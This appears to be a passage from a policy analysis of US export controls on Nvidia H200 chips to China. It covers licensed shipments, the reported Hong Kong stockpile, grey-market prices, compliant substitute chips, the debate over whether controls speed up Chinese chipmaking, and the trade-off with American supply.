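Washington was not holding up H200 sales to China. By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to work faster. Yet on 14 July he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that by August ByteDance and Tencent had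 each received about 10,000 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that their American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

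The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Kessler had also said in July that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in the warehouses and not yet counted them as sales, or the sources may have given too high a number.

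If the chips are already in reserve outside the mainland, China could greatly increase its access by admitting them, without any new sale from Nvidia. Admitting 600,000 H200s would have cut the end-of-2025 ratio, before rentals, from 8.9 to 6.7. Counting only chips on the mainland leaves out this reserve, while counting all American exports wrongly includes it in the compute Chinese labs already have.

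### Where the demand went

Some buyers turned to the unofficial market. According to AsiaOne, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, four times the official price, though it includes the rest of the server. Servers with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices give smugglers a strong incentive, but the threefold rise also suggests that smugglers were not meeting demand. Growing demand for AI and more expensive memory probably account for part of the rise.

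Other buyers chose weaker, export-compliant chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price above $35 billion. If each card stays under 4,800 TPP, the main licensing threshold since 2023, it counts for at most 0.3 H100e. Three million cards would then provide up to 900,000 H100e, as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. These are orders, not deliveries, and cards of this type are poorly suited to large training runs because they usually lack fast links to one another, but they could still run many smaller models.

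An earlier policy change had a similar effect. After Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, the *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips into China in about three months. The ban probably caused only part of this. Prosecutors say that Supermicro servers worth $510 million went to China in April and May, and buyers must have arranged many of those orders before the ban. Blackwell chips were also becoming widely available at the time, which gave smugglers a better product to sell.

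How far smuggling made up for the lost H20s depends on whether the chips are used to train models or to serve users. A smuggled B200 can do about 15 times as much arithmetic as an H20 but has only twice the memory bandwidth. A modest number of smuggled chips could therefore replace all the training capacity the H20s would have provided, and even leave China better off. Replacing their capacity to serve users would take one B200 for every two H20s.

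Buyers can also stockpile before a rule takes effect. In the last month before the December 2024 memory controls, Chinese companies rushed to buy enough Samsung memory for about 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, at eight stacks per chip. The stockpile postponed the shortage, so anyone judging the controls by Huawei's 2025 output would have thought them useless. Even a few weeks' warning can let buyers stockpile a year or more of supply.

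Chinese chips are also taking a larger share of the home market. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (TrendForce, 2026) forecast that they would capture nearly 90 per cent of it in 2026. That share can rise because Chinese factories make more chips or because fewer foreign ones arrive, and it also depends on which chips the analyst counts. If Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100e, a 90 per cent share means that only about 120,000 come from abroad, a quarter of what smugglers alone brought in during 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. TrendForce's figure therefore probably covers only lawful sales, and it does not show that China has almost stopped using foreign chips.

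### Whether controls speed up home production

Nvidia has long argued that controls help its Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang says that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. On this view, every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer that pays for Huawei's next chip and helps improve its software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the roll-out of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened.

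Analysts at the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations reply that Beijing would push its companies towards Chinese chips whatever Washington did. China set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since Nvidia wants the sales and the institute has campaigned for tight controls.

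The H200 episode favours the second view, at least for now. Washington allowed the sale of a better chip than any Chinese company could make, and Chinese buyers wanted it, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on superior Nvidia hardware. So lifting a control in 2026 did little to slow substitution.

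Export controls may still have sped up China's push to make its own chips. By 2026 Chinese officials had watched Washington ban the A100, H100, H800 and H20, then allow the H20 again. They had good reason to fear that it would cut off the H200 as well. Beijing's caution about relying on American chips may be a lasting effect of the earlier bans, in which case selling chips now cannot undo it. Critics may therefore be right that controls sped up China's push between 2019 and 2025, but wrong that sales would help today.

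A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on memory and chipmaking machines limits what Huawei can sell them. While memory supply limits Huawei's output, the extra demand mainly raises its prices. That demand can increase production only later, if Huawei and its suppliers invest the profits and can buy or build the machines they need. A chip ban is therefore unlikely to have added much to Chinese chip output in 2026, but it could add more in the 2030s.

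Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the dispute:

- Investment plans that Chinese chipmakers and the state approved shortly before and after each change of policy. If controls drive investment, it should rise after the H20 ban and slow after Washington allowed the H200. If it follows the same path through both, Beijing's own plans matter more.
- Huawei's unsold stock once memory becomes plentiful. If it sells everything it can make even with Nvidia in the market, protection from competition matters little. If chips pile up whenever Nvidia is allowed in, Huang has a point.
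- The behaviour of Chinese companies that are free to choose. Their orders for two million H200s suggest that many would leave Huawei if Beijing let them, so the crucial unknown is whether Beijing would have restricted imports without any American controls.

The first comparison is the most practical, but the policy changed so often in 2025 and 2026 that investors may have ignored individual decisions. A factory takes years to pay for itself, and a sensible company would not cancel one because of a licence that the US government might withdraw within months.

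### What Chinese orders take from American buyers

A change of policy can also alter the leader's supply. Whether selling a chip to China leaves fewer for Americans depends largely on whether Nvidia already has it in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and recorded sales of the H100 and H200 outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP therefore finds only weak evidence that selling the old stock would deprive American buyers. This conclusion is uncertain because the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, and some Americans might have bought the chips at the price offered to China.

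Making new H200s, by contrast, requires processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and manufacturers had sold out of all three for at least part of 2026. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. The H200 uses an older process, but the two processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, and TSMC has been converting older lines to the newer one. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly gave the capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips, which is direct evidence of a trade-off between the two chips.

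The institute estimates that Americans could lose 1.7 units of compute for each unit China gains, because H200s and B200s use the same kind of memory. An H200 takes six stacks and a B200 takes eight, so the memory in one H200 would supply 6/8 of a B200. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, and 6/8 × 2.3 is about 1.7. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot expand production at all and that Americans would buy every chip made with the freed memory.

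Even at that limit, the diversion has little effect on the national ratio. The United States is on course to gain about 27 million H100e in 2026, and Chinese factories are on course to make 1.1 million, a ratio of 25. Sending China a million new H200s would cut the ratio to 13 if Americans lost nothing and to 12 if they lost 1.7 million H100e, so almost all the fall comes from China's gain. The diversion matters more to individual companies that are waiting for chips, especially those that depend almost entirely on Nvidia, such as xAI.

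An unused chip is the worst outcome for both countries. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s between January and early March, before Beijing had agreed to admit them. By IFP's method, making them could have delayed up to 425,000 H100e of American chips, more than ten times what had reached the mainland by November. The January rule was supposed to prevent such diversion, but it gave officials no way to detect it.

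Closing a route can return some of this capacity. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on rented chips to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News, but Kress expects orders from other customers to make up the difference. If Americans gained the use of three quarters of the million H100e that China rents, and China replaced half of what it lost, the ratio in the rental example would rise to 7.3 instead of 7.0.
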